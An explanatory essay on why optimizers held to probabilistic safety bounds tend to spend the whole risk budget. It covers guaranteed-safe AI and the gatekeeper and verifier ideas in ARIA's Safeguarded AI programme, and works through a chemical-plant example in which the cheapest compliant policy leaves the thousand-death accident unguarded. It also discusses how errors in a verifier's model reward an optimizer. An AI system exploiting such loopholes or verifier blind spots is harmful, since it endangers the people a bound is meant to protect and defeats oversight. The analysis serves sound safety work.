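# How optimizers use up the risk that probabilistic safety bounds permit

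## What does a probabilistic safety bound permit?

A probabilistic safety bound requires the probability of a specified harm to stay at or below a stated number. For instance, a regulator might require that a chemical plant run for a year with no more than a 1% chance of a serious accident. The *risk budget* is the total probability of harm that a specification permits over a stated period or task, which in this example is 1% over the year.

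Safety engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long worked with probabilities of this kind, and some researchers now want similar bounds for AI systems. In both settings, the bound usually applies to an *optimizer*, which here means anything that searches for the option that scores best on some objective. A planning algorithm is an optimizer, and so, roughly, is a firm deciding where to save money. Precautions take money or time, so an optimizer can often score better by taking more risk, which gives it a reason to use up the risk budget. A bound that limits only the probability of harm doesn't restrict which harms the optimizer risks.

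### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that advanced AI should be held to quantitative guarantees. It starts by criticising testing, which can find dangerous behaviour but proves little when it finds none. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day. A million miles of self-driving without an intervention suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but only while driving conditions stay the same. The estimate may stop holding if other drivers grow more aggressive around self-driving cars.

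Their alternative has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world. For a chemical plant, it would cover the reactions, the pipework and the way human operators respond to an alarm. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* works out whether the AI system meets the specification in the world the model describes, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

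Formally, a policy π is a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Specialists in robust optimization call this an ambiguity set, and it lets modellers keep several distributions when they can't settle on one. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set". For a bound on harm, the number is the probability of a violation and the permissible set runs from 0 up to a threshold, ε. Every policy whose number falls in that range qualifies. The definition doesn't rank these policies, and the proposal doesn't specify how developers should arrive at one.

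Dalrymple and colleagues prefer a formal proof that the system always meets its specification, but such proofs are hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, and harder for neural networks. Where nobody can find one, they accept a proof that the probability of violation is below some figure or, failing that, an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation grows. They rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof concise enough for people to read and check). A sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and outright proof can be too, as the special case in which the bound is zero. One of their examples, for which an absolute proof is hard to imagine, is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and must verify that each sequence's risk of harmful application stays below a conservative bound.

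Even a perfect proof that a policy is safe in a world model gives only a probabilistic guarantee in reality, because the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy that provably never violates its specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ over n steps. If δ is one in a million, that probability is about 99% over ten thousand steps. Requiring certainty would rule out nearly every useful system and misrepresent the safety of the few that remained.

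There are good reasons to accept a proved bound. It covers every situation in the model rather than only the ones testers happened to try, and developers have to write their assumptions down where a regulator can dispute them. But a proved bound of 1% differs from a proved bound of zero, because a person or an algorithm can decide what the 1% consists of. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure of optimization. Under a probability cap, the specification stops favouring less risk once the risk is below the threshold, but the system's task may still favour more.

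### What ARIA has done with the idea

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that models the consequences of another, autonomous AI system and keeps it within agreed limits. The gatekeeper's main job was to prove that the autonomous system met its specification, such as "a quantitative upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences". In a diagram of the scheme, an evaluator labels each trajectory (one possible course of events) as unsafe or not, and deployment goes ahead if at most p% of trajectories are unsafe for every starting condition in an infinite family. If a trajectory that kills one person and a trajectory that kills a thousand are both labelled unsafe, they count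 equally towards that limit.

The guaranteed-safe AI framework doesn't require a specification that caps only the probability of harm, though that is the simplest kind that fits the framework and the easiest to write. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention societal risk curves, which state how often per year accidents of each size may happen, and they want the public to deliberate over which risks a specification should allow.

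The programme has since moved away from the gatekeeper. Nine research teams took on applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). By that November the agency had cancelled the strand that would have developed specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default. His successor as programme director, Nora Ammann, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports moving the £18 million set aside for that strand into open-source tools for modelling and proof. She also says the programme changed course partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

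The agency also dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027. It still includes some work on probability bounds. Ammann still gives, as an example specification, an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists teams working on languages for probabilistic specifications. But the cybersecurity projects aim at machine-checked proofs about software and hardware, and the cancelled call was probably the programme's best chance to show an optimizer controlling a real physical system under a probability bound. Most of the evidence on how optimizers behave under such bounds therefore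 has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from planning, reinforcement learning and industrial regulation.

### Chance constraints and cost limits

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper gave the probability bound its standard mathematical form in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). A *chance constraint* is the second half of this problem:

maximize f(x)  subject to  P( g(x, ξ) > 0 ) ≤ ε

Here x is the decision, f(x) is the gain from it, ξ stands for everything uncertain, and g is positive exactly when the harmful event happens. The problem is to find the decision with the largest gain among those that keep the probability of the harmful event at or below ε. How strict this limit is depends on what counts as the event. A 1% limit on "any accident" is much stricter than a separate 1% limit on each of four kinds of accident, since the four could add up to a 4% chance of an accident.

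Many systems act again and again, and each action changes the situation in which they take the next. The usual model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), and Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard treatment. At each step t the system is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. It collects a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), incurs a separate safety cost c(sₜ, aₜ), and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and action. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

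maximize E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where E_π is the average over everything that could happen under the policy, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that gives later steps less weight. The number d is the *cost limit*. In words: collect as much reward as possible while the expected total of the safety cost stays at or below d.

The two kinds of limit coincide when the cost is 1 if the harmful event happens and 0 otherwise, the event can happen at most once, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The expected total cost then equals the probability of the event. In other cases the two limits can differ greatly. A limit of 0.01 expected deaths allows a 1% chance of one death but only a 1-in-100,000 chance of a thousand deaths, while a 1% limit on the probability of a fatal accident allows a 1% chance of either.

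If the cost counts accidents without discounting, a limit on expected cost is at least as strict as a limit of the same size on the probability of any accident. By Markov's inequality, the chance of one or more accidents cannot exceed the expected number of them. The expected number can be much higher, since a policy with a 1% chance of any accident might have dozens in that 1% of cases. With discounting, the cost limit can be looser than the probability limit. At γ = 0.99, an accident at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of an accident at the start, so a policy could meet a cost limit of 0.01 even if an accident were certain at that step. Anyone who reads a discounted cost limit as a probability of harm may be badly wrong about what it allows.

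A limit also needs a unit, which is easy to leave out. Some proposals set the limit per action, as Yoshua Bengio and colleagues do with a bound on harm that the system checks at run time. If the limit is one in a million per action, and each action independently carries that full risk, a controller that acts once an hour (8,760 times a year) has about a 0.9% chance of causing at least one harm in a year. A controller that acts once a minute has about a 41% chance. Under a limit per episode, where an episode is one complete run of a task, the yearly chance likewise depends on the number of episodes.

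The unit also matters when there are many copies of a system. If a hundred plants each have a 1% limit per year and their accidents are independent, the limit allows a 63% chance of at least one accident per year. A 1% yearly limit on the whole fleet, shared equally, would allow each plant about 0.01%.

### A plant with four possible accidents

An invented example shows what a probability cap leaves up to the optimizer. An AI system runs a chemical plant for a year. Four accidents are possible, each with a guard that would prevent it entirely. The accidents are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add.

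| Accident | Probability if unguarded | Cost of the guard | Deaths if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | $1 million | 1 |
| B | 0.5% | $2 million | 2 |
| C | 1% | $10 million | 1,000 |
| D | 1% | $5 million | 5 |

The specification caps the probability that the plant has any accident during the year at 1%. Without guards the risk is 3%, so the AI system has to buy some, and its objective is to spend as little on them as possible. Neither the objective nor the specification includes deaths. A real operator would fear lawsuits and prosecutions after a disaster, but the example leaves these out to isolate the effect of the cap.

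As a chance constraint the problem is small enough to write out in full. Let x be 1 for a guard that the system buys and 0 for a guard that it skips, with money in millions of dollars and probabilities in percent:

minimize x_A + 2x_B + 10x_C + 5x_D  subject to  0.5(1 − x_A) + 0.5(1 − x_B) + (1 − x_C) + (1 − x_D) ≤ 1

There are sixteen ways to buy or skip four guards. Ten of them leave a risk above the 1% cap, and the other six comply. In the table below, expected deaths are the sum of each unguarded accident's probability times its death toll.

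| Left unguarded | Spending on guards | Probability of an accident | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $18 million | 0% | 0 |
| A | $17 million | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| B | $16 million | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| A and B | $15 million | 1% | 0.015 |
| D | $13 million | 1% | 0.05 |
| C | $8 million | 1% | 10 |

The cheapest choice that complies is to guard A, B and D for $8 million and leave C, the accident that kills a thousand people, unguarded. A verifier would also certify the next cheapest choice, which leaves D unguarded instead of C. It costs $5 million more, and its expected death toll is 200 times lower.

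## Why does the best permitted policy usually sit exactly at the limit?

Under the 1% cap, the cheapest way to run the plant carries a risk of exactly 1%, because leaving C unguarded uses one full percentage point. In most problems with a probability cap, the best permitted policy also sits exactly at the limit, for a general reason that doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A policy's *slack* is the part of the risk budget it leaves unused. A constraint is *binding* if the best permitted policy has no slack and a looser limit would allow a better one.

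### The exchange argument

Take a policy π that complies with room to spare, and suppose that some other policy π′ earns more but is too risky. Let the system draw a random number before it starts, then follow π′ with a small probability q and π otherwise. Write R for expected reward and ρ for the probability of harm. The mixture has

R = (1 − q)R(π) + qR(π′)  and  ρ = (1 − q)ρ(π) + qρ(π′)

Reward and risk both rise in a straight line as q rises. Because π had slack, some positive q keeps the mixture within the limit, and that mixture earns more than π does. So π wasn't the best permitted policy. The gain keeps growing until the risk reaches ε, which happens at

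q = (ε − ρ(π)) / (ρ(π′) − ρ(π))

The argument works for any policy with slack, as long as a better policy exists. So if a system can mix policies, a best permitted policy with slack must also be the best policy with no cap. If the cap makes the best achievable result worse, the optimizer uses all the risk the cap permits.

Many systems don't need the random number because they have a control that can be adjusted gradually. If a slightly hotter reactor produces slightly more and is slightly more dangerous, an optimizer below the risk limit can raise the temperature until it reaches the limit. This works only if the risk changes smoothly with the control.

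The plant has no such control, since it either buys a guard or doesn't. Suppose the regulator lowers the limit from 1% to 0.7%. Leaving C or D unguarded now breaks the limit, as does leaving both A and B unguarded. The best remaining choice is to leave only B unguarded, which saves $2 million compared with guarding everything. Its risk is 0.5%, which is 0.2 percentage points below the limit.

By the exchange argument, a mixture can do better. If π is "guard everything" and π′ is "leave C unguarded", the formula gives q = (0.7 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.7.

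| Choice under a 0.7% cap | Expected spending on guards | Probability of an accident | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave B unguarded | $16 million | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| Leave C unguarded with probability 0.7, otherwise guard everything | $11 million | 0.7% | None |

The mixture saves $7 million on average instead of $2 million, and it uses the whole risk budget. No other mixture of the sixteen choices saves more under this cap, because C's guard costs the most per percentage point of risk it removes.

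The mixture complies with the cap only on average over the random draw. Once the system has drawn its number, the plant runs for the year at a risk of either 0% or 1%, and 1% is over the cap. A regulator could reasonably rule the mixture out by requiring the cap to hold after the draw, but a plain chance constraint doesn't require that. The definition of a policy in the guaranteed-safe AI proposal explicitly allows random choices, so a verifier that computed the overall probability of an accident would certify the mixture.

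### Complementary slackness

The same conclusion follows from putting a price on risk. Instead of capping the probability of harm, charge the optimizer an amount λ for each unit of it, so that it maximizes R(π) − λρ(π). The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. At λ = 0 risk is free, and as λ rises the optimizer moves to policies that are no riskier than before and usually safer. The right price for a given cap is the lowest one at which the optimizer has a choice that complies. That price and the slack of the best permitted policy π* then satisfy

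λ × (ε − ρ(π*)) = 0

This is *complementary slackness*. If a product is zero, at least one of its factors is zero, so a cap with a positive price has no slack and a cap with slack has a price of zero. (The price is also what a little more permitted risk would be worth to the optimizer, its shadow price.)

The proof is short. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, gave it for a limit on long-run average cost, and the algebra is the same for a probability. Suppose a policy f maximizes R − λρ and has a risk of exactly ε. Since no policy u does better at that price,

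R(f) ≥ R(u) + λ(ε − ρ(u))

If u complies, the last term is zero or more, so u earns no more than f, and f is a best permitted policy. If λ is positive and u complies with slack, the last term is positive and u earns less than f. Every other best permitted policy is therefore at the limit too.

Such an f exists under three assumptions that Beutler and Ross make. Every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it, at least one policy stays strictly below it, and there is some state that the system can always get back to, whatever the policy. As λ rises, the average cost of the optimizer's choice may equal the limit at some point, and that choice is then f. Otherwise, the average cost jumps from above the limit to below it at some value of λ, where two policies, one on each side of the limit, score equally well. If a biased coin toss decides which of the two to follow at every step,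 the average cost changes continuously with the bias, so some bias puts it exactly at the limit.

The reinforcement-learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári explains in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), that a price alone doesn't determine how often to follow each policy. In the plant under the 0.7% cap, the right price is $10 million per percentage point of risk. At that price, leaving C unguarded saves $10 million and incurs a charge of $10 million, so it ties with guarding everything, as does every mixture of the two. An optimizer given only the price could settle at any risk from 0% to 1%, because only the cap distinguishes 0.7% from the rest. We therefore shouldn't expect a system with a fixed penalty for risk to end up at a stated limit. The argument applies to systems that optimize subject to the limit itself.

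*Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (2021) constrains a probability distribution over where a system will be, so that at most ε of it lies outside a safe region. If the unconstrained distribution already satisfies this limit, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the method scales the outside part down and the inside part up until exactly ε remains outside.

### The linear program behind a constrained decision process

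A CMDP can have far more policies than the plant, but it still reduces to a linear program when the unknowns are how often the system takes each action in each state, rather than the policy itself. The objective and all the constraints are then sums of these unknowns with fixed weights.

For a policy π, the *occupancy measure* ν(s, a) is the long-run share of time that the system spends in state s taking action a. With discounting, it becomes

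ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

If the starting state has distribution μ, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′, the problem becomes

maximize Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to:

- Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), for every state s
- Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d
- ν(s, a) ≥ 0

The first constraint requires the time spent in a state to match the rate at which the system starts there or arrives from elsewhere. The second is the cost limit d, rescaled to match ν. Once a solver has found the best ν, the policy takes action a in state s with probability ν(s, a) / Σₐ′ ν(s, a′). Szepesvári shows that a policy that uses only the current state can reproduce the occupancy measure of any policy, even one that uses the whole history, so restricting the search to such policies doesn't worsen the best achievable result.

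Without the cost limit, the possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A linear objective always has a best point at a corner. The cost limit cuts the solid with a flat plane and removes the part that exceeds the limit. If the best corner remains, the limit makes no difference. If the cut removes that corner and every other equally good one, the new best point must lie on the cut, because from any point strictly within the limit, a small enough step towards the old best corner would improve the objective without exceeding the limit.

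The cut also makes a new corner wherever it crosses an edge of the solid. Each edge joins two deterministic policies, so each new corner is a mixture of one policy over the limit and one under it. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) finds this structure in the problem of tracking several remote sources. The optimal policy there is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies, one of which breaks the constraint.

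A policy at a corner of the linear program randomizes in at most one state. A corner has at most as many non-zero unknowns as there are constraints, not counting the requirement that the unknowns not be negative. Here there is one constraint for each state plus one for the cost limit. Every state that the system visits needs at least one action with a non-zero share of the time, which leaves at most one non-zero unknown for a second action in some state. If the cost limit has slack, no unknown is left over and the policy is deterministic. Altman's book on constrained processes devotes a section to the number of randomizations, and Beutler and Ross report the one-state result for their own problem in a note added in proof.

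You can check a two-state example from Szepesvári by hand. In the left state, the system can stay put, for a reward of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1. In the right state, it can only stay, for a reward of 1. A separate safety score is the same as the reward, except that moving right scores −1, and this score must average at least zero. Only the first step counts. Suppose the system starts in the left state with probability 0.8.

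Let y be the share of time spent moving right. The reward is 0.2 + y and the safety score is 0.2 − y, so y can be at most 0.2. The best choice is y = 0.2, which gives a reward of 0.4 and a safety score of exactly zero. When the system is on the left, it then moves right with probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The best permitted deterministic policy never moves right, so it gets a reward of only 0.2 and leaves slack of 0.2. The optimal solution has three non-zero unknowns, which is consistent with the counting argument for two states and one limit.

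A specification might also limit several harms separately. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved that with K limits on long-run average costs, the system never needs to randomize in more than K states. According to *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), an optimal policy needs at most r + 1 deterministic policies, where r is the number of independent limits that bind, so limits with slack don't add to the count.

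### A limit on the whole run

A cap on the probability that anything goes wrong during a run doesn't immediately fit this scheme, because whether a run counts as safe depends on its whole history. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) handles this by adding one bit to the state, which records whether the run has been safe so far. It then searches for the right penalty for unsafe runs by repeatedly halving an interval, which yields two deterministic policies, one too risky and one safe enough. A single random draw at the start decides which to use. The paper sets the odds so that the overall probability of safety is exactly the required level, because using the riskier policy more often lowers the expected cost.

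In one example, a controller manages a simulated fishery and has 100 time steps to catch as much as possible. It must keep the stock above 13 units throughout with a probability of at least 75%. Below 13 units, the population almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. The optimal controller uses the full 25% chance of failure that the limit allows. When the stock runs into trouble, the controller tries to catch whatever is left, because a run that has already failed can't fail again.

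Schmid and colleagues call such policies controversial because they deliberately break the constraint in some runs to reduce the average cost. They think the formulation suits systems that restart many times and for which the constraint stops mattering once broken. Neither a chemical plant nor a fishery that collapses for good fits that description well.

### When slack remains

The simplest exception is a limit that is too loose to matter. With no guards at all the plant has a 3% risk, so under a 5% cap the optimizer buys no guards and leaves 2 percentage points of the permitted risk unused. The price of risk is then zero. Schmid and colleagues call such a problem trivial and check for it first. They say the cheapest policy is most often not safe enough and the safest one too expensive, and Beutler and Ross also treat that as the case of most practical interest. Neither paper counts real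 cases, so "usually" rests on their judgement and on the fact that a limit has little purpose if nobody would break it anyway.

Slack can also appear when guards save the operator more than they cost. Suppose we add to the plant example that any accident would cost the operator $1.2 billion. A 1% chance of an accident is then an expected loss of $12 million, which is more than the guard for C or D costs. A 0.5% chance is an expected loss of $6 million, which is more than the guard for A or B costs. The optimizer therefore buys all four guards even though the bound doesn't require it, and the whole risk budget is slack.

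If an accident costs the operator only $600 million, the guards for A, B and D still pay for themselves, but C's guard costs $10 million and saves an expected $6 million. The optimizer therefore leaves C unguarded, at a risk of 1%. That leaves slack under a 2% cap, but under the 0.7% cap the optimizer is back at the limit. An optimizer takes every change that improves both safety and performance, and the remaining changes trade one against the other. Slack remains only if those trades stop being worthwhile before the risk reaches the cap.

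Slack also remains when the available policies are few and differ widely in risk, as with the plant's four guards under the 0.7% cap. Without mixing, leaving B unguarded is the best choice for any cap from 0.5% up to just below 1%, so the slack can range from zero to almost half a percentage point. This matters less in a large system, because a plant with a thousand small precautions has so many combinations that one will probably come very close to any given cap.

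Even when the choice is continuous, the best policy can take less risk than the limit permits if the risk jumps. *Stochastic Programming with Probability* (2007) gives an example in which an investor divides money between a secure asset and a risky one, and must meet a condition with at least a stated probability. When the required probability is above 0.65, the best portfolio holds none of the risky asset. The probability of meeting the condition can then only be 0 or 1, so it is 1, well above the required level. The constraint still affects the choice, since the investor would choose a different portfolio without it. The exchange argument fails here because no gradual change leads from the safe portfolio to a better one at the limit.

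Mixing would remove the last two kinds of slack, so they remain only where mixing is forbidden or impractical. There are good reasons to forbid it. Szepesvári notes that random choices, in self-driving cars for example, raise questions of accountability and are hard to explain or reproduce. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018), a planning algorithm for missions such as underwater exploration, looks for deterministic policies partly because mission planners can interpret and repeat them more easily.

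Szepesvári shows that a ban on randomization can reduce performance by as much as the whole difference between the best and worst policies. The ban also makes planning harder. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2023) points out that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when the system takes only two steps, which means that no known method is fast on every large instance. Planners often use approximations instead, and conservative ones leave additional permitted risk unused.

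But banning coin tosses doesn't necessarily ban mixing. Ross showed that, under a single limit on long-run average cost, a fixed rotation between policies does as well as the best random policy. If the plant could hire C's guard by the day and the danger were the same every day, it could hire the guard for about 110 days a year and go without it for the other 255. This schedule would have the same cost and risk as the random draw. A system could also let its choice depend on some irrelevant detail, such as the last digit of a temperature reading, which works much like a coin. A regulator who wants to keep the slack would have to rule out these substitutes too, for instance by applying the cap to each day as well as to the year.

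### At the limit in the model and at the limit in the world

All these arguments are about probabilities inside the world model, so a policy whose modeled risk is exactly at the limit can have a real risk well above or below it.

Suppose the true probability of accident C, if unguarded, is 1.2% rather than the estimated 1%. The mixture that leaves C unguarded with probability 0.7 then has a true risk of 0.84%, which breaks the 0.7% cap even though the certificate is valid under the model. If the engineers had instead been cautious and the true probability were 0.5%, the true risk would be 0.35%. Half the permitted risk would be unused, but only because the engineers overestimated the danger, since the optimizer would still have used the full 0.7% in the model.

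A policy exactly at the limit will exceed it if the model underestimates the risk even slightly. The deterministic policy, which leaves B unguarded at 0.5%, would stay within the 0.7% cap even if the true probability were 40% higher than the model's estimate. Switching to the mixture saves another $5 million but gives up that margin. The optimizer makes the switch because neither the objective nor the constraint accounts for the chance that the model is wrong.

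A single plant's operating record won't quickly show whether its true risk is 0.7% a year or twice that. It would have an accident about once in 143 years at the lower risk and about once in 71 at the higher, so decades of safe operation would be unremarkable in either case.

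## What is the last unit of permitted risk worth to the optimizer?

The shadow price of risk is the derivative dV/dε, where V(ε) is the best result the optimizer can achieve with a risk limit of ε. Its units might be dollars per percentage point of permitted risk.

In a smooth problem this derivative equals the Lagrange multiplier λ. Suppose a decision x earns f(x) and carries a risk ρ(x), and combine the two in the Lagrangian

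L = f(x) − λ(ρ(x) − ε)

At the best permitted decision x* the risk is exactly ε, so the second term vanishes and L equals V(ε). If the limit changes a little, x* and λ both change with it, and

dV/dε = [f′(x*) − λρ′(x*)] dx*/dε − [ρ(x*) − ε] dλ/dε + λ

The first bracket is zero because no small change in x improves L at x*. The second is zero because the limit binds, so only λ remains. To a first approximation, then, the gain from a looser limit doesn't depend on how the optimizer readjusts its decision. This is an instance of the *envelope theorem*.

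### A sea wall

A town wants the cheapest sea wall that meets a safety limit, and walls cost $1 million per metre of height. The highest surge in the wall's lifetime follows a normal distribution with a mean of m metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The chance that this surge tops the wall must be at most ε. The cheapest wall that complies stands exactly at the (1 − ε) quantile, which is the height that the surge exceeds with probability ε:

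h = m + z, where Φ(z) = 1 − ε

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. Differentiating gives dh/dε = −1/φ(z), so the shadow price is $1 million/φ(z) per unit of probability, or $10,000/φ(z) per percentage point.

| Permitted risk | Wall height above the mean surge | Shadow price per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 m | $0.057 million |
| 1% | 2.33 m | $0.375 million |
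| 0.1% | 3.09 m | $3.0 million |
| 0.01% | 3.72 m | $25 million |

The price rises as the limit tightens because higher surges are rarer. One more centimetre of wall stops only the surges that would have topped the old wall by less than a centimetre. That centimetre costs $10,000 at either limit, but it removes 0.027 percentage points of risk at a 1% limit and only 0.0034 at a 0.1% limit.

A tight risk limit need not be expensive overall, even at a high price per percentage point, because so little risk is left to remove. Going from 1% to 0.1% adds 76 centimetres to the sea wall and $0.76 million to its cost. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, ask how much more capacity an electricity distributor needs to halve its chance of a shortage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The same halving adds only 20 centimetres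 to the sea wall. Deo and Murthy show that, as the permitted probability approaches zero, the minimum cost grows at a rate that depends mainly on the separate distribution of each uncertain quantity. Heavy-tailed quantities are much more expensive to guard against. If the chance of exceeding a height were inversely proportional to the square of that height, every halving of the risk would multiply the height of the wall by 1.41.

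The shadow price also measures what the optimizer gains from each unit of risk that the verifier misses. Suppose the verifier's model understates the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Under a 1% limit, the town can build for a true risk of 1.1% and save about $36,000. Under a 0.1% limit, the same error lets the true risk double to 0.2% and saves the town about $212,000. So a stricter limit makes the verifier's mistakes more valuable to the optimizer.

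Banks seem to respond to this incentive. International rules let them use their own estimates of trading risk to calculate how much capital they need. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks under-report that risk more when their equity capital is low. In the quarter after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its self-reported risk levels substantially more often. A bank has the most to gain from a lower capital requirement when its equity is low.

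### The plant's frontier

The chemical plant's *frontier* is the lowest expected spending on guards that it can achieve at each level of the cap. Suppose the AI system may choose at random between sets of guards, and the regulator gradually loosens the cap from zero. The system gives up guards in order of their cost per percentage point of risk removed, starting with the highest. C's guard goes first at $10 million per point, followed by D's at $5 million. B's guard costs $2 million and A's costs $1 million, but each removes only half a point, so they follow at $4 million and $2 million per point.

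| Cap | Guard that the system gives up | Shadow price per percentage point | Expected spending at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | C | $10 million | $8 million |
| 1% to 2% | D | $5 million | $3 million |
| 2% to 2.5% | B | $4 million | $1 million |
| 2.5% to 3% | A | $2 million | $0 |

If an optimizer can mix policies, the value of the last unit of permitted risk never falls as the cap on risk tightens. If it did, mixing a stricter policy with a looser one would outperform the supposedly best policy at the same level of risk.

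The frontier is four straight segments that meet at kinks. Along each segment, the system varies how often it omits one particular guard, so each point of risk is worth the same. At a kink, it has stopped using that guard entirely and starts omitting the next. A cap of exactly 1% falls on a kink, so it has no single shadow price. Loosening the cap saves $5 million per point, but tightening it costs $10 million per point, and a solver could correctly report any multiplier from $5 million to $10 million. A regulator who took a reported $5 million as the cost per point of a stricter cap would underestimate that cost by half.

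### When the price misleads

If the regulator bans mixing, the frontier becomes a step function. The plant spends $18 million under any cap below 0.5%, $16 million from there to just under 1%, and $8 million at 1%. At 0.7% the derivative is zero, because loosening the cap to 0.9% saves nothing. The cap still costs the plant money, since raising it to 1% would save $8 million.

A charge on risk can't reproduce the best choice under the 0.7% cap either, which is to leave only B unguarded. A charge low enough that B's guard isn't worth buying (under $4 million per point) is also too low to make the guards for C and D worth buying. More generally, Weitzman (1974) notes in *Prices vs. Quantities* that without convexity, there may be no price that supports a given level of output. Convexity here means that whenever two combinations of cost and risk are achievable, so is every combination on the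 straight line between them.

The size of the failure is called the *duality gap*. For any charge λ, the lowest value of "spending + λ × (risk − cap)" is a lower bound on the cost of complying with the cap. Under the 0.7% cap, the highest such bound is $11 million, at a charge of $10 million per point. The cheapest compliant choice without mixing costs $16 million, so the gap is $5 million, which is also what the mixture saves. Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016) prove in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* that the gap equals the saving from randomizing whenever some mixture's risk is strictly below the cap.

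In one of their examples, a planner must cross a grid with at most a 2% chance of hitting an obstacle. The best single policy has an expected path length of 130.8 and a risk of 0.64%, which leaves more than two-thirds of the permitted risk unused. A shorter route of 98.7 has a 2.28% risk. Taking the shorter route 83% of the time, and the safer one otherwise, gives an expected length of 104.2 and a risk of exactly 2%. Improvements this large may be unusual, though. When Ono and colleagues generated 200 problems with random obstacles, mixing improved on the best single policy in only 37 of them, often marginally.

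Non-convexity can also mislead an algorithm that adjusts its decision in small steps. *Stochastic Programming with Probability Constraints* (Andrieu, Cohen and Vázquez-Abad, 2007), the source of the earlier portfolio example, gives another example in which the best permitted decision is about −2.05, with a multiplier of 0.88, and the best decision without the constraint is 1. An algorithm that starts near 1 is so far from the safe region that a small step barely changes the probability of failure. It therefore stays where it is while the multiplier grows almost without limit, so the multiplier's enormous value is an artefact of the starting point.

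On/off decisions are a problem for electricity markets too, since a generator either runs or doesn't. *A Chance-Constrained Stochastic Electricity Market* (2019) finds the best on/off decisions first, holds them fixed, and calculates prices from the remaining continuous problem. These prices support a market equilibrium, but they can't be used to value a change large enough to switch a generator on or off.

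### What a limit implies about lives, and about other limits

Dividing the shadow price by the expected deaths per unit of risk gives the value of life that a limit implies. If water over the sea wall would kill ten people, a 1% limit implies spending up to $3.75 million to avert one expected death, and a 0.1% limit implies spending up to about $30 million. A regulator who wouldn't defend the figure a limit implies has a reason to reconsider that limit.

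A cap on the probability of any accident may not imply a consistent value for averting a death, as the plant example shows. Under the 1% cap, the system pays $5 million for D's guard, which averts 0.05 expected deaths, or $100 million per death averted. It pays $200 million per death averted for A's and B's guards, but does not buy C's, which would avert ten expected deaths at $1 million each.

We can also use shadow prices to compare limits across deployments. Suppose a second town faces the same surges but pays $3 million per metre. Under the same 1% limit, its shadow price is about $1.1 million per point, three times the first town's. If the first town tightened its limit to 0.9% and the second loosened its limit to 1.1%, together they would save about $68,000 with the same total risk. Moving the limits further in the same directions would save more, until the two shadow prices were equal.

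But the transfer also moves danger from the people behind one wall to the people behind the other. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* gives another reason for caution when the regulator doesn't know the costs. If the benefit of safety in one place doesn't depend on the level of safety in the other, either a fixed limit or a charge is always at least as efficient as tradable limits. Separate towns seem to fit that condition.

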